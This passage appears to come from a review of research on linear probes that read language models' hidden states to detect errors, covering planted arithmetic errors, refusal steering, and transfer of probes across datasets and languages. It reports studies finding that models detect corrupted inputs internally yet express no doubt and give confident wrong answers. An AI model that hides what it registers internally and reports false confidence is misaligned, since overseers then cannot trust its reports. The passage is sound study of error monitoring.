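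The probe misses capability gaps more often than near misses, which seems odd because a problem far beyond a model's ability ought to be easy to recognise. The study doesn't test why this happens, but its definitions suggest a cause. In a near miss, some continuations from the last step examined still reach the right answer, so the model hasn't fully settled on its wrong answer, and the hidden states may show this. In a capability gap, the model may settle firmly on a wrong answer and leave hidden states much like those of a correct solution. The probe would then be detecting commitment to an answer, which Kumaran also found in models' stated confidence. One could test this by checking whether the continuations in capability gaps reach the same wrong answer.

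The hidden states contain information that separates the kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe, using the success rates of the continuations as targets for failed attempts. For the larger model, the original probe scored a fatal-step failure higher than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new one. The two probes also differ in ways other than their targets, and the new one was worse at detecting wrong answers overall. A probe trained to find the fatal step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that used only the attempt's length (46.9%).

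### Detecting a bad input without predicting the outcome

A probe may also detect that something is wrong without predicting whether it will matter. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and changed an earlier answer in the conversation to a wrong one, for instance by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or using the wrong unit. They then tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the rest of each problem.

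Linear probes distinguished altered conversations from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The best score from the output probabilities ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The models almost never expressed doubt in their answers. When asked to rate their confidence, they mostly used two extreme values, and the error rate did not clearly differ between the two.

However, the probes did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the model solved the unaltered problem. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models detect the corruption internally but don't report it or act on it.

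Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The probes learned to detect corruption, and every conversation in the failure test was corrupted, so there was little reason for their scores to vary with the outcome. A probe trained on the outcomes might do better. The test also had few failures to predict, because a failure counted only if the model had solved the unaltered problem, and the models solved only 23 to 31% of those. The reported percentages fit a sample of 86 problems, which would mean at most about 27 failures per model.

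The probe may be detecting some simpler property of the altered answers rather than faulty arithmetic, since most of the signal appears after a single layer, which could hardly have redone the calculation. Probes trained on four kinds of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, which rules out a cue specific to one kind but not a cue that all five share.

Using the probe to trigger repairs achieved little. One program had the model redo the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The share of corrupted conversations with alarms then fell from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy didn't improve. It had little room to improve, because the planted errors had lowered it by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Another program sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. With Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and made no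 correct answers wrong.

### Refusals and confident errors

Kazei's probes detected refusals better than mistakes. The test of Qwen3-1.7B included obscure questions, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, to separate not knowing a fact from being asked about recent events. The model got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but never refused one. All 147 refusals concerned events after its training data ended. A signal that predicts this model's refusals therefore depends heavily on dates and gives no warning of its errors on the obscure questions.

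Strongly pushing the hidden state towards refusal made 97% of the wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, typically "As of", but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Writing the opening phrase for the model, without changing its hidden state, had about the same effect. The strongest push away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all the correct answers unchanged.

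Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into thousands of candidate features. One feature corresponded closely to the refusal phrase, but none marked confident wrong answers as a group. Kazei suggests that this model answers by default, and that a confident error occurs when it tries to answer without having the fact. If so, these errors need not leave any mark in the hidden states. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in those states, so it could have missed a feature that marks these errors.

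Llama 3.2 3B is an exception. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a probe of its hidden states predicted correctness 24.9 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt did. The advantage was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Llama's size falls between theirs, so size doesn't explain the gap. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. This may have strengthened their internal signal by training the network on the kind of correctness labels normally used to train a probe, but this comparison can't show whether the gap comes from that training or from other differences between the two families.

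### Transfer to other questions and languages

A probe can also miss errors when new questions differ from its training data. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the probes' average AUROC on the three ordinary question sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on another raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but barely helped GPT-2. On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than chance. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98, so the information was present in the models, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

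These tests train probes on misconceptions and evaluate them on ordinary questions, where P(True) already works well. In practice, it matters more whether a probe trained mostly on ordinary questions works on misconceptions that nobody has flagged.

Changing the language is a cleaner test because the questions stay the same. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French answers from Qwen3 8B and applied it to five other languages without retraining. The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers. The table shows results on a set of translated factual questions, with the hidden states taken at the end of the model's own answer.

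| Language | Accuracy of the model | AUROC, trained on French | AUROC, trained on the same language | ECE, trained on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance from the training language. Spanish and Japanese fit this well, but the probe worked better in Russian than in English, so distance is only a rough guide. They also conclude that calibration depends mainly on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. These results don't clearly support this, since the model was equally accurate in French and Spanish but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 in French and 0.20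 in Spanish. A baseline that used only the model's overall accuracy had an ECE of 0.04, lower than the probe's in every language, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

Output probabilities detected errors better across languages than they did on misconceptions. The answer's average token probability had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, where it easily beat the French-trained probe. It was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 to 0.62, but rescaling might fix much of that.

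P(True) did much worse here, with AUROCs of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.60 in the same three languages, although it had scored above 0.9 on ordinary questions in the study by Cho and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts. Cho and colleagues also supplied the right and wrong answers to be judged, whereas Qwen3 had to judge answers it had just written. Kadavath and colleagues also found that it is harder for models to judge their own answers.
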